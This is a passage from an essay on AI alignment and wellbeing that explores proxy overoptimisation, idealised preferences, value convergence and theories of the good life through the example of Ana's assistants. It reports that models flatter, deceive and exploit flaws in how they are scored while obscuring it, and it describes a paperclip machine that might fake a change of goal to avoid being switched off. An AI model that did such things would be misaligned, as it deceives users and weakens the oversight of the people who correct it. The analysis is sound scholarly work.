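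Language models provide some evidence of overoptimisation, where further training on a proxy makes the real results worse. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second system that predicts how people would rate each answer. Neth reports that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found that, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, results improved and then worsened as training against a simplified reward model continued. According to Cross and colleagues, the losses in GPT-3 models followed regular scaling laws, so a formula could describe them.

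More recent failures look similar. According to Neth, models trained on human feedback flatter and deceive because users like the results. He also cites 2025 research in which models exploited flaws in how their coding and problem-solving were scored, and obscured what they had done. One partial remedy is to train against several reward models at once, so that an answer has to do well on all of them. This helps when the reward models make different mistakes, but not when they all make the same one.

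These results are good evidence that proxies fail when they are optimised hard, but much weaker evidence that a small error in the goal loses most of the value. For example, a flattering assistant that told Ana her draft was brilliant would do her some harm, but she would still have the draft, and her sister could still tell her the truth about it.

### Whether anything will optimise that hard

The fragility argument also depends on intense optimisation, which a capable system may not do. It might value many things, refuse to use certain means, or stop once its goal is nearly achieved. In the version of Neth's example where the sister can sink to −10, an assistant that accepts any score within 0.1 of its maximum could stop with y at about 0.4. Ana's total would then be 4.6 instead of −5.7, so nearly all the damage comes from pursuing the last 0.1 of the assistant's score.

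But such a goal doesn't require the assistant to stop there, and a system that can gain the last tenth of a point with almost no extra effort has no reason not to, so designers would have to build in the restraint.

It is also uncertain how much control any one system will have. A commenter in *What is human morals and metamorals?* agreed that relentless optimisation for an imprecise goal would probably make the universe dull, but thought this could happen only if a single agent gained and kept an overwhelming advantage. Neth's example shows how several agents could help. Suppose one assistant cares only about the novel, the other only about the sister, and each controls half of Ana's 20 units. Although neither has the right goal, together they take her to 3.32 of each, the same result as the best plan.

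This works because the assistants leave out different things. If both leave out the sister, dividing Ana's time between them doesn't help the sister, and assistants built on language models with similar training may well leave out the same things. The even split also matters because if the assistants fought over Ana's time, the fight could use up much of it.

People may also be able to correct the goal while the system is running. An error then does damage only until someone notices and fixes it, so the total harm depends on how fast it accumulates and how fast people respond. A system that controls most of an economy may not be as easy to correct as an assistant that manages Ana's calendar, especially if the correction would lower the system's score.

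### Ways to hold an optimiser back

If intense optimisation makes small errors in a goal very harmful, designers could limit how hard a system optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several proposals for doing this. One is the quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2016. It picks at random from the top fraction of its options instead of always taking the best. Suppose an assistant ranks 1,000 plans for Ana's year, and an error in its goal puts a disastrous plan at the top. A maximiser would choose that plan every time, while a quantiliser that picks with equal probability from the top 10% would choose it one time in a hundred.

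However, the quantiliser usually misses the best plan, even when its goal is correct. It is also safe only if disasters are rare among the plans it rates highly. At the railway junction, where there are only four options, picking at random from the top half would still crash the trains half the time.

Stopping early is simpler. Neth suggests letting an AI system pursue the best proxy available, switching it off when things start to get worse, and then looking for a better proxy. If Ana starts with 3 of each, this could leave her at 6.58, very close to the best she can have. We only need to tell whether her life is improving, not measure how good it is. Even that can be difficult, because the harm may take years to appear, and something else may have caused it. If Ana and her sister drift apart, the cause may be the assistant, or it may be that the sister has had a baby. The system also has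 to let people switch it off.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose changing the proxy as the optimisation proceeds. At each stage, people identify the attribute where a little more effort would add the most value and the one where a little less would lose the least, and tell the system to trade only between those two. Under their assumptions, this leads to the best possible outcome if everything else stays fixed. Neth objects that anyone who could do this could already measure every attribute and its effect on total value, so they would hardly need a proxy.

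He is just as sceptical that rationality will solve the problem. The assistant that forgot Ana's sister, for example, has consistent preferences. An agent with complete and consistent preferences maximises some utility function, but that function could be very different from ours.

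## Whether people's values would converge through reflection or competition

If nobody can write down Ana's values without error, an assistant could instead aim at what she would want if she knew more and thought more clearly. If everyone who reflected well came to want much the same things, her two assistants and her sister's would all have much the same target. Competition might also make values converge by eliminating agents whose values put them at a disadvantage.

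### What she would want if she knew more

Philosophers developed the idea of idealised (or reflective) preferences partly to explain how people can want things that are bad for them. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind at moments when they could make a difference. A desire is rational if it survives this process. Ana's wish for another hour of videos might fade if she stopped at ten every evening to vividly picture the next morning.

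In 1986 Peter Railton treated the better-informed person as an adviser. In his example, Lonnie feels ill while travelling and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk is hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear liquids. On this account, Ana's good depends on what her adviser would want for Ana as she is now, which may differ from what the adviser would want for herself. A fully informed Ana would gain nothing from a writing class, but she might still want the actual Ana to take one.

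Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) extends the idea to everybody and gives the work to an AI system, which would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The system would act where these wishes agreed, and it would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, someone asks for box A because she thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. An assistant that hands her box A gives her what she asked for but not what she wanted. She would agree once she saw inside the boxes, but no single fact would settle the choice between the novel and the sister.

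### One person, several endpoints

The question of what Ana would want if she were fully informed may not have a single answer. David Velleman objected to Brandt in 1988 that the same facts can affect a person differently depending on how the person pictures them. Ana could learn how badly most first novels sell from a table of figures or from an evening with a bitter novelist, but perhaps only the novelist would put her off writing.

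Railton's adviser has a related problem, because comparing the lives Ana could lead seems to require knowing what each would be like from the inside. In 1994 David Sobel pointed out that some lives depend on not knowing about others, such as the life of an Amish person who has no idea what the rest of society offers. An adviser who remembers city life can't have that experience. She could temporarily forget the city, but she would then have to compare the lives from memory. Sobel also worried that a fully informed adviser might see the actual person's life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and decide that the person would be better off dead.

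Connie Rosati added in 1995 that a person's character limits what she can appreciate. Someone who could appreciate every possible life might have so little of Ana's character left that Ana would have no reason to take her advice. A defender could require the adviser to care about Ana and keep Ana's character. That would help, but someone would have to decide which parts to keep, and the advice could depend on that decision.

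Clear reasoning doesn't always lead to one answer either. Ana had circular preferences: writing over a phone call to her sister, the call over videos, and videos over writing. Reversing any one of these removes the contradiction:

| Preference she reverses | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| Videos over writing | Writing, call, videos |
| Writing over the call | Call, videos, writing |
| The call over videos | Videos, writing, call |

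All three repairs are equally small, and each puts a different activity first. Ana might have views about which preference to give up, but those views could conflict too.

The order in which an assistant grants her wishes may matter even more. If it first finds her a job in her sister's city, she may make friends there, spend her weekends with a nephew and lose interest in the novel. If it first gets her a year off to write, she may discover that she loves working alone and be content to visit her sister once a month. In both cases she could sincerely approve of how things turned out.

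An assistant that may choose among endpoints can choose the one that is easiest to satisfy, such as a life of videos. This is a problem even if no endpoint is the correct one and Ana might be happy with any of them. In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that a person can't leave everything to her idealised self, because she has to decide which of many possible idealised selves to trust.

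### Reasons to expect agreement

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, concludes that convergence is unlikely but gives several arguments for it. People with very different outlooks already value health, wealth and autonomy. Many of their moral disagreements are really about facts. For example, two people might disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to affect society differently. Very capable AI systems could settle many of these factual questions and point out errors in reasoning that people would recognise once shown.

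People's experience of changing their minds offers some support for convergence through reflection. Someone who comes to a new moral view after reflection can often give reasons that would have persuaded her earlier self. People also tend to give weight to the opinion of a thoughtful person who has considered a moral question longer than they have, much more than they would if the question were whether a song is good.

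Another argument is that conflicting wishes may become one wish when we describe them more abstractly. Suppose one person loves pizza and wants no seafood to exist, while another loves seafood and wants no pizza to exist. Neither would like the other's ideal world, but both want tasty food and would be fairly happy in a world where everyone eats what they like. Since there are fewer abstract things to want than concrete ones, many concrete wishes must fall under the same abstract wish. At a high enough level of abstraction, perhaps everyone wants something like human flourishing.

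However, an assistant has to act in a concrete world. We can write person i's utility for a world w as

$$u_i(w) = h(m_i(w))$$

where m_i(w) is how much tasty food that person finds in the world, and h gives higher scores to worlds with more of it. The pizza lover and the seafood lover share h but not m, so they can still rank the same two worlds in opposite orders. At the most abstract level, where the only options are "good" and "bad", everyone agrees, and the agreement tells an assistant nothing about what to do.

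The food example turns out well because each person cares mainly about what they eat themselves. It would be harder to satisfy someone who thinks nobody should eat animals. Ana and her sister might agree that Ana should lead a worthwhile life, but the sister thinks novels are vanity, so they would still disagree about how Ana should spend her Saturday mornings.

Moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, would give a better reason to expect agreement. If it is true, careful people might discover the same moral truths from different starting points, as mathematicians in different countries prove the same theorems.

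### How narrow the target is

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best one. If they are right, rough agreement on values might not be enough. By the best future, they mean the best one humanity could realistically achieve, which they place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half that value. They measure value by gambles, as decision theorists measure utility, and set human extinction at 0. A future worth exactly half as much as the best one is then as good as a gamble with equal chances of the best future and extinction.

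They then describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, with no war and very little suffering, even among animals. By their measure, this too could fall far short. Its people might mistreat digital minds or be wrong about what makes a life go well, and it might be far too small.

One flaw can matter this much if the value of a future is the product of several factors. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, while one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. Fewer than 2% of futures are worth at least half that much.

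The result depends heavily on multiplying the five factors. If we average them instead, the future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.87, and roughly 69% of futures are worth at least half that. A bad score on one factor ruins the total only if the others are worth little without it, as with Ana's novel and her sister. The factors may also not be independent, since a society that thinks carefully about digital minds will probably think carefully about other things.

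The argument from size depends on how much value more resources add. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so if value is proportional to resources, a utopia confined to the Milky Way has only one 20-billionth of the value of the best future. Many people would say that value levels off well before that. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that a great future is also hard to reach on most views with an upper limit. If the limit applies to the whole universe, humanity's share is so small that value still rises almost in proportion to resources. If a view limits how much good and bad things count separately and then combines them, a tiny proportion of bad things can cancel most of the good. A great future is easy to reach on only a small group of views, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find implausible.

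But views that philosophers find implausible may be common among ordinary people. Ana might be satisfied if life went well for her and those around her, and nothing appalling happened elsewhere. Answering readers in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes a similar view and says that such views may be harder to defend than they look but are not "totally doomed". He adds that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one need not be bleak. It could still be far better than the present, with real joy and freedom.

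One reader in the thread accepts that the target is narrow but questions whether society should aim at it. The reader suggests that if people will probably miss the best future anyway, they would do better to improve the institutions and habits that reliably make things better. This would also suit Ana, who could be much better off than she is now without having the best possible life.

### Whether agreement would last

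Forethought argues that present agreement is a poor guide to what people would want after much more reflection. Health and money help with almost any purpose, so people can agree about them without sharing any final goal. Once everybody has plenty of both, people will have to decide what to use them for, and a life designed for pleasure may look very different from one designed to satisfy preferences.

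Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. Polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church until 1890, when its president, under pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. If conformity often works like this, similar opinions don't show that people reached them by similar reasoning.

Forethought compares reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same place and each walk 10 metres will still be close together, whichever way they go. After 100 miles, even a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart. People may agree now only because they have done very little moral reflection so far.

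The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers together. If each takes one-metre steps in random directions, they will typically be about 14 metres apart after 100 steps and about 140 metres apart after 10,000. But if every step also took each of them 1% of the way towards the same landmark, they would typically stay about 10 metres apart however long they walked. The comparison illustrates how small differences can grow, but it gives no reason to think that nothing draws people's values together as they reflect.

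Historical changes in values may not be good evidence that people's values would converge through reflection. Over the last few centuries, attitudes to slavery, women and democracy have improved in many countries, and the World Values Survey finds that industrialised societies tend to shift towards secular values and self-expression. But Forethought points out that modern people would naturally see a trend towards modern values as progress. The trend may also reflect who won the major wars or which values suit an industrial economy. Even if the progress is real, it happened partly because wronged groups could protest and strike. Chickens can't do that, and people kill about 200 million of them a day, while designers could create digital minds that never complain.

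### With moral facts and without them

Moral facts could give people's values something to converge on, but Forethought doubts that they would be enough. It asks whether most people with power would come to hold the right moral view and be motivated to act on it. If moral facts don't depend on what people want, the right view may strike them as alien. If believing that something is right always gives a person some motivation to do it, people might avoid learning moral facts that would require them to give something up. If belief doesn't always motivate, they might learn the facts and carry on as before.

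Forethought gives the example of someone buying her partner a birthday present. After countless years of reflection, she might conclude that her partner's interests matter no more than a stranger's and that she should spend the money differently. Even if she knew this now, she would probably still buy the present.

This shows only that moral facts might not produce agreement in practice. They still could if the truth is less alien than Forethought expects, or if people accept it in stages. As Forethought says, it would be hard to explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC, but thousands of years of smaller changes brought other people to see it. Forethought also discusses the view that people can directly recognise the value of a good experience by having it, which might draw even selfish people towards the right answer. Forethought sees some merit in this view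 but thinks nobody should be confident of it.

If there are no moral facts of this kind, the right values for Ana may be the ones she would reach by reflecting in the way she chooses. Forethought argues that other people, reflecting in their own ways, would be unlikely to reach the same ones. Even two people who became classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, would reach the same values only if they also agreed on what happiness is, which experiences are best, and which brains or computers produce them most efficiently. Forethought argues that people have too little in common to settle all these questions the same way.

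This argument depends on the target being narrow. A shared human nature probably won't be enough if two people must settle on the same one of an enormous number of possibilities, but it may be enough if any of a million would do. Agreement also doesn't require moral facts. Vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved camera-like eyes because both faced similar problems, and creatures that have to live together may similarly arrive at rules against theft.

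Forethought concludes that convergence among humans alone is less likely than either no convergence or convergence that also includes aliens and AI systems. It argues that only something outside human nature could lead people to exactly the same values, and that this would probably lead other minds to those values too. If convergence required less exact agreement, human nature could explain more of it, and the conclusion would be weaker.

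### When different values put people in conflict

Ana should fear her sister's ideal future only if reflection leaves the sisters with different values and value is fragile, so that even a slight difference would make one sister's ideal future nearly worthless to the other. If the sisters come to agree, they want the same future even if value is fragile. If they still differ slightly but value isn't fragile, each may find the other's ideal future a little disappointing.

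Carlsmith thinks that some arguments about AI rely on an unstated assumption that people would agree after reflection. Some of his friends would accept two futures that Yudkowsky considers ruined: a single perfect experience repeated for ever, and life in simulations without any contact with reality. If they would still accept these futures after reflection, Yudkowsky's argument implies that they are as dangerous to him as a machine that maximises only paperclips. Similarly, classical utilitarians want a universe full of bliss, while negative utilitarians, who care above all about preventing suffering, might prefer an empty one.

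People also resemble the AI systems that worry Yudkowsky and his colleagues. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects the first such systems to have competing impulses, and their eventual goals to depend on exactly how they resolve those conflicts. Carlsmith notes that this describes people quite well. Taken to its extreme, the argument implies that Ana should not trust even her future self, because by then a book may have slightly changed her values.

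Carlsmith does not accept that conclusion. He believes a great many people would create a much better future than a paperclip maximiser would, and he questions several of the argument's assumptions. But he regards the idea that people would agree after reflection as a convenient hypothesis that still needs defending. If people can live with one another's ideal futures despite their differences, they may also be able to live with AI systems whose values are slightly wrong.

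### Trading instead of agreeing

People who never agree could still share the future so that each gets most of what they want. Forethought considers this the most likely way to reach a mostly great future. Suppose most people want a free and happy civilisation like the common-sense utopia, while a minority wants as many happy beings as possible. If the majority had the Milky Way and the minority had all the other reachable galaxies, both would get nearly everything they wanted.

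Trade works best when people want different things. Two people who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Sometimes one arrangement can satisfy both sides, as when people who value bliss and people who value wisdom build a society whose members are blissful and wise. But both sides gain much less if they want as many resources as possible for incompatible purposes.

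The outcome also depends on the terms of trade. Suppose plan X is worth 10 to Ana and 1 to her sister, and plan Y is worth 5 to each. X has the higher total, by 11 to 10. But the unit on each woman's scale is arbitrary, so we could triple the sister's numbers, and Y would then have the higher total, by 20 to 13. Nash bargaining, a standard model of negotiation, avoids this problem by multiplying the two women's gains. Y has the higher product whichever unit we use, by 25 to 10 or by 75 to 30.

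The gains depend on what happens if they fail to agree. Suppose that without a deal, the sister would be 10 points worse off than we assumed. Her gains rise to 11 under X and 15 under Y, so X now wins by 110 to 75, and she gets the plan she likes less because she has more to lose if they don't agree.

Threats could make bargaining harmful. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless he gives her what she wants. If she carries out her threat, Bob may think the world is worse than if they had never met. Forethought says that even a few such cases could cancel most of the benefits of trade if suffering counts for much more than happiness, but admits it has not studied the problem closely. Trade also depends on people with good values having something to offer, which becomes less likely if a few people hold all the power.

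### What competition would select

Competition could bring values together without anybody reflecting, for example by making patient people richer. If two people start with equal savings and earn 5% a year, and one reinvests everything while the other spends half the return, the first will be about 11 times as rich after a century. Forethought notes that altruists may save more because they care about people in the distant future, but someone with self-centred goals, such as building a vast number of statues of himself, can be just as patient.

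In a December 2025 talk, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that a society of competing AI systems might develop something like human affection, loyalty and anger at cheats. He reasoned that humans evolved these traits under fierce competition because groups whose members cooperate tend to defeat individuals who don't. He was responding to a common fear that fierce competition among AI systems would eliminate every value except the drive to survive and spread.

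A repeated game shows how this could work. Suppose two agents get 3 points each when they cooperate and 1 each when neither does. An agent that cheats a cooperative partner gets 5 in that round, but the partner never cooperates with it again. If there is always an 80% chance of another round, cooperating throughout is worth 15 points on average:

$$\frac{3}{1 - 0.8} = 15, \qquad 5 + \frac{0.8 \times 1}{1 - 0.8} = 9$$

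The second sum shows that cheating at the start is worth only 9. If the chance of another round were 20%, cheating would be worth 5.25 and cooperating 3.75.

Millidge lists several conditions for cooperation, including roughly equal power and a memory of how others have behaved. Power matters in the game because an agent strong enough to keep taking 3 points a round after its partner stops cooperating earns 17 points by cheating and only 15 by cooperating. Millidge also thinks very capable systems might not need values at all, because people rely on rules such as "don't steal" partly to avoid working out when stealing would benefit them, and a powerful enough system could work this out every time.

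In the discussion of the talk, one commenter objected that agents who cooperate only because it benefits them are not friends, since a friend still cares about you when you have nothing to offer. Others doubted that the cooperation would include humans, and one pointed to how people have treated other animals. A reply that seems to be Millidge's concedes that competition doesn't always produce goodness and that cooperation among AI systems need not involve people. His argument explains how competition could once have produced kindness, but it gives much weaker grounds for expecting AI systems to be kind to us.

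*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes how competition could change even a system's final goal. Suppose a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would make 1,000 of them if left alone, but there is a 90% chance that its worried programmers will switch it off. It can expect to make 100. If it could reassure them completely by changing its goal so that half its effort went to what they want, it could expect to make 500. Its present goal therefore gives it a reason to adopt a different one. This works only if others can see at least part of its goal, because otherwise the machine could pretend to have changed it.

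Miller and colleagues suggest that if many equally powerful systems competed to survive, each might keep giving up a little of its original goal to become a more trusted ally or a more credible opponent. The survivors could end up with nearly the same utility function. In their story, most survivors also come to care slightly about human welfare, because the paperclip machine once had to reassure its programmers, and the systems later adopted a little of one another's goals to build trust. Miller and colleagues add that their analysis does not weaken the case for worrying about advanced AI.

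Values survive such a contest if they help a system deal with others who can help or hurt it, so people might count for very little once they could do neither. Ana does have some influence over her assistants, because she can cancel her subscription. If competing companies kept whichever features made customers like her stay, their assistants might become more alike. But this might not make her life go better, since she could stay because an assistant had helped her finish the novel or because it found better videos.

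## How satisfying preferences differs from making a life go well

An assistant can satisfy Ana's preferences, and keep her as a customer, without making her life better. Whether it makes her life better depends on what wellbeing is. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, divides the answers into three kinds that are now standard. Hedonists hold that the best life for Ana is the happiest one. Desire theorists hold that the best life for her is the one that best fulfils her desires. Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good for her whether she wants them or not.

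### Pleasure and the experience machine

Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain. The best argument for this is that it is hard to see how anything could benefit Ana if she never enjoyed it. If she took no pleasure in writing her novel, felt no pride in it and was no happier afterwards, it would seem odd to say that finishing it benefited her.

Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their intensity and duration, as if pleasure were a single sensation. Parfit replies that quenching a great thirst, listening to music and knowing that your child is happy have no distinctive feeling in common, but people want each of these experiences while they are having it. He calls the theory based on this shared feature preference-hedonism. Near the end of his life, Sigmund Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be confused and euphoric.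 According to preference-hedonism, Freud's life went better that way, even though the torment wasn't pleasant.

*The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) presents the hardest case for any hedonist. The machine stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. You choose your experiences in advance, and once inside you don't know that you are there. If only experiences matter, Ana should get in, because the machine could give her the experience of writing the novel and having dinner with her sister every Sunday.

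Nozick thinks we would refuse to plug into a machine that gave us any experience we wanted, because we want to do things, not just feel as if we had done them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and there is no answer to whether someone who has spent years in a tank is brave or kind. In 1989 he described people who are proud of their art and happy in their families, while critics secretly laugh at them and their children detest them. Few parents would want that life for a child, however good it felt.

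Surveys suggest that most people do refuse, though not always for Nozick's reasons. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84% of participants in a 2014 study by Dan Weijers turned the machine down, but about a third of those who refused ignored the terms of the example, for instance by worrying that the machine would break. People also tend to prefer whatever they already have. When Felipe De Brigard asked small groups of students to imagine they were already in the machine, only about half chose reality, whether he told them nothing about their real lives or said they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. The share fell to 13% when real life was in a maximum-security prison, but that may show only that the students disliked the idea of prison.

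Weijers tried to remove this bias by asking about a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* reports that 54.5% of 82 people said the stranger should choose the machine, whereas only 16% of 79 people said they would enter Nozick's original machine themselves.

These results weaken the machine objection to hedonism, but they don't remove it. Nearly half of the people Weijers asked still chose reality for the stranger. We can also compare two lives that feel exactly the same, one real and one in a machine, so that nobody has to switch. Hedonists have to call them equally good, and many people find that hard to believe.

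A hedonist can reply that valuing real achievements is useful because people who pursue pleasure directly usually get less of it. That may be true when Ana has to find her own pleasure. But a very capable assistant could supply it directly, and she would then no longer need to believe that achievements matter.

### Desire and the addict

In the simplest desire theory, Ana's life goes better when something she wants is true, and worse when it isn't. Stronger desires count for more, and she doesn't have to feel satisfied or even know that she got what she wanted. The theory explains what is wrong with the experience machine. Ana wants to write a novel, and in the machine she only seems to write one.

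*Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) takes a good argument for the theory from Peter Railton. What is good for a person must have some connection with what she would find attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. It is hard to believe that we could benefit Ana by giving her things that will never interest her. The theory can also explain why friendship and knowledge seem good for everyone, since nearly everyone wants them. Economists had a more practical reason to adopt it, because they can observe choices but not pleasure.

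Nozick doesn't accept this explanation of his own example. He thinks contact with reality matters whether or not we want it, and that we want it because it matters. A desire theorist also has to accept that anyone who really wants to spend her life in the machine would be better off there.

Parfit's addict is a harder case. Someone offers to inject you with a drug that will make you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The dose gives no pleasure, but going without it for more than an hour hurts badly. You will always have free supplies, so you can satisfy the desire as soon as you wake.

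Theories that Parfit calls "summative" add up fulfilled desires and subtract frustrated ones. Suppose an injection addicts you to a drug, and every morning you want a dose and get one. If each dose counts for 5 and your frustrated wish not to be an addict counts for −100 in total, you are 5 points ahead after 21 mornings and gain another 5 every morning after that. On such a theory the injection has improved your life, yet hardly anyone would agree to have it.

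An assistant that maximised such a total would have strong reason to give Ana desires like these. A craving for videos would serve that aim well, because it is strong, comes back every night and is very easy to satisfy.

We could try ignoring any desire that a person would rather not have. Parfit rejects this because someone in agony strongly wants it to stop, and would also rather not have that desire. If we ignored the desire, we would have to say that the agony isn't bad for them. Heathwood adds that animals and unreflective people have no views about their own desires, but their lives can still go well or badly.

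Parfit favours counting only "global" preferences, those about someone's whole life or a large part of it. Ana would prefer a life without the craving, so on this view satisfying the craving doesn't help her. That is the right answer about the drug, but some people have no preferences about their lives as a whole, and those who do may be badly informed. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood and can now stay or work outside as a cook or gardener. He chooses to stay, but he has no idea what life outside would be like.

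Heathwood suggests counting only desires for things that truly appeal to a person. The psychologist Kent Berridge, who studies addiction, argues that people can want something without liking it, and Parfit's addict seems to want the drug in this way. Under Heathwood's proposal, the morning doses count for nothing. The proposal may be the best repair, but an assistant would find it hard to apply, because a record of what Ana watches doesn't show whether the videos appeal to her or she just keeps reaching for them.

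### Goods she need not want

Parfit's examples of objective goods include knowledge, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and being aware of true beauty. His examples of bad things include being deceived or manipulated and losing one's liberty. The main argument for such a list is that people usually want things because they think those things are good. Ana wants to write the novel because she thinks it is worth writing, and she would find it odd to be told that it is worth writing only because she wants to.

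The philosopher John Rawls imagined a case that supports this argument. A brilliant mathematician knows everything relevant about the lives open to her and would rather count blades of grass. If wanting something is what makes it good, counting grass is the best life for her. Some desire theorists accept this conclusion. Anyone who thinks she is wasting her life probably believes that some activities are better for her than others, whatever she wants.

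The hardest case for a list theorist is someone who has everything on the list and cares about none of it. Suppose achievement ranks high on the list, and an assistant steers Ana into writing three admired novels that bore her. It is hard to see what she has gained. Critics also call such theories élitist. Defenders usually reply that a list can include running one's own life, and that nobody has a right to impose a way of living on Ana just because it would be good for her.

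It is also unclear how anyone could know what belongs on the list, except by judging examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that hedonists and desire theorists rely on the same kind of judgement.

Parfit ends with a theory that combines the others, though he does not commit to it. Perhaps it is good for Ana to do worthwhile things while strongly wanting to do them. Pleasure in something worthless might then have no value, and neither might an achievement she does not care about. This is like the earlier example in which Ana's utility was the novel multiplied by the sister, so each was worth little without the other. If wellbeing works like that, an assistant that maximised only her enjoyment, or only her achievements, could leave her with almost no wellbeing.

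### When a satisfied preference does not benefit her

Anyone drawn to the desire theory has to explain why people sometimes get what they want and are no better off. One reason is false belief. Heathwood imagines longing for a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. The usual fix is to count only what he would want if he fully appreciated the facts, but this raises the difficulties with idealised preferences described earlier.

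Defining a person's good by what he would want if he were better informed also weakens the connection between his good and what attracts him. The philosopher James Griffin says he might love caviar if he had trained his palate, but giving him caviar now would not benefit him. Railton's better-informed adviser need not want the actual Griffin to have caviar, but the adviser would have to wish him well. If we require the adviser to want only what is good for Griffin, we are using the idea of his good to explain itself.

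Heathwood would rather leave the desires as they are and say that eating the pie is good in itself but bad overall, because being ill will frustrate many other desires, such as the desire to go for a hike. This explanation works when a mistake has consequences that the person minds. The young monk's mistake may never have such consequences, since he could live contentedly in the monastery without discovering that he would have loved to be a gardener.

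His case is close to adaptation, in which people stop wanting what they can't have. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that the social theorist Jon Elster thought adaptation happened unconsciously, to relieve the discomfort of wanting something out of reach, and that his account doesn't rely on any objective idea of wellbeing. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum are more concerned with people who have come to expect little because they are poor or oppressed.

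According to the philosopher Hugh Breakey, Elster objects that adaptive preferences aren't autonomous, while Sen and Nussbaum object that these preferences lead people away from objective goods and hold back social change. A rich man who unconsciously talks himself out of wanting a yacht illustrates Elster's objection, but he has lost nothing that would worry Sen or Nussbaum. A girl who can't go to school and deliberately trains herself not to mind may be as autonomous as her situation allows, but she still misses an education.

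A desire theorist who ignores every preference formed by adapting to circumstances will ignore many sensible ones, because nearly everybody adapts. If Ana once hoped to be a concert pianist and has stopped minding that she isn't, she is probably better off for it. Ignoring poor people's preferences also risks treating them as unable to judge their own lives. But accepting every preference would imply that an oppressor can improve people's lives by lowering their expectations. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that anyone who defends universal norms has to draw distinctions among the things people actually desire. A desire theorist who draws them by asking which desires are for objective goods has given up the desire theory.

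Parfit proposes keeping the theory but also counting the desires that a person would have had in the other lives open to her. He imagines choosing between going to a party and reading *King Lear* at home, knowing that he would be glad of either choice. If he would be only mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have read the play, the play gives him the better evening. Similarly, a woman who doesn't miss an education may still be worse off without one, because she would have been much gladder to have it.

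This handles many cases of deprivation, but it means comparing how strongly two versions of a person would feel when only one of them exists. It also gives a powerful optimiser an easy way to score well. If an assistant could make Ana intensely glad about almost any life, it could choose the life that is easiest to provide and then make her love it.

Self-sacrifice raises a different problem, which Mark Overvold pointed out in 1980. An act of self-sacrifice has to be voluntary, informed and against the person's own interests. Suppose Ana knowingly gives up a year to nurse her sister, because that is what she most wants to do. If getting what she most wants is always best for her, then giving up the year wasn't against her interests, so it wasn't self-sacrifice.

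Devoted parents seem to gain when their children flourish, and so do people who have given years to a just cause when it wins, which counts against excluding desires for other people's good. Heathwood instead adds up all the desires that each possible year would fulfil for Ana. Nursing her sister might fulfil one desire worth 10, while a normal year would fulfil desires for writing, friends and sleep worth 5 each. She prefers the year of nursing, but it is a sacrifice because it contains less total fulfilment, 10 against 15.

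But adding up desires also made the addict seem better off, and Parfit solved that case by not adding them up. Heathwood can keep both answers only if we can separate desires for what truly appeals to a person from mere urges.

Some desires have nothing to do with the life of the person who has them. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who is believed to have a fatal disease, and strongly wanting him to recover. They never meet again, and Parfit never learns that the stranger was cured. According to the simplest desire theory, the cure makes Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible. If it did, an assistant could improve Ana's life by secretly helping people she had once felt sorry for.

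One repair, which Parfit calls the Success Theory, counts only desires about a person's own life. Things can still harm her without her knowledge. Parfit imagines living in exile, out of touch with his children, while the education he gave them ruins their lives. The theory counts this as bad for him because he wanted to be a good parent and has failed. But if an avalanche kills one of the children, the theory implies that this isn't bad for him, because their survival isn't part of his life. It also excludes a football fan's desire for her team to win, although a victory may be the best thing that happens to her all year.

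Another repair, in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, is to say that a person benefits only if they both desire something and are aware of it. The fan then benefits when she learns that her team has won, and Parfit would benefit if he heard about the cure. But a partner's affair wouldn't harm Ana if she never found out and it never affected her. The repair therefore loses one of the desire theory's main advantages over hedonism, which was explaining how hidden deception can harm someone.

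### Preferences as evidence

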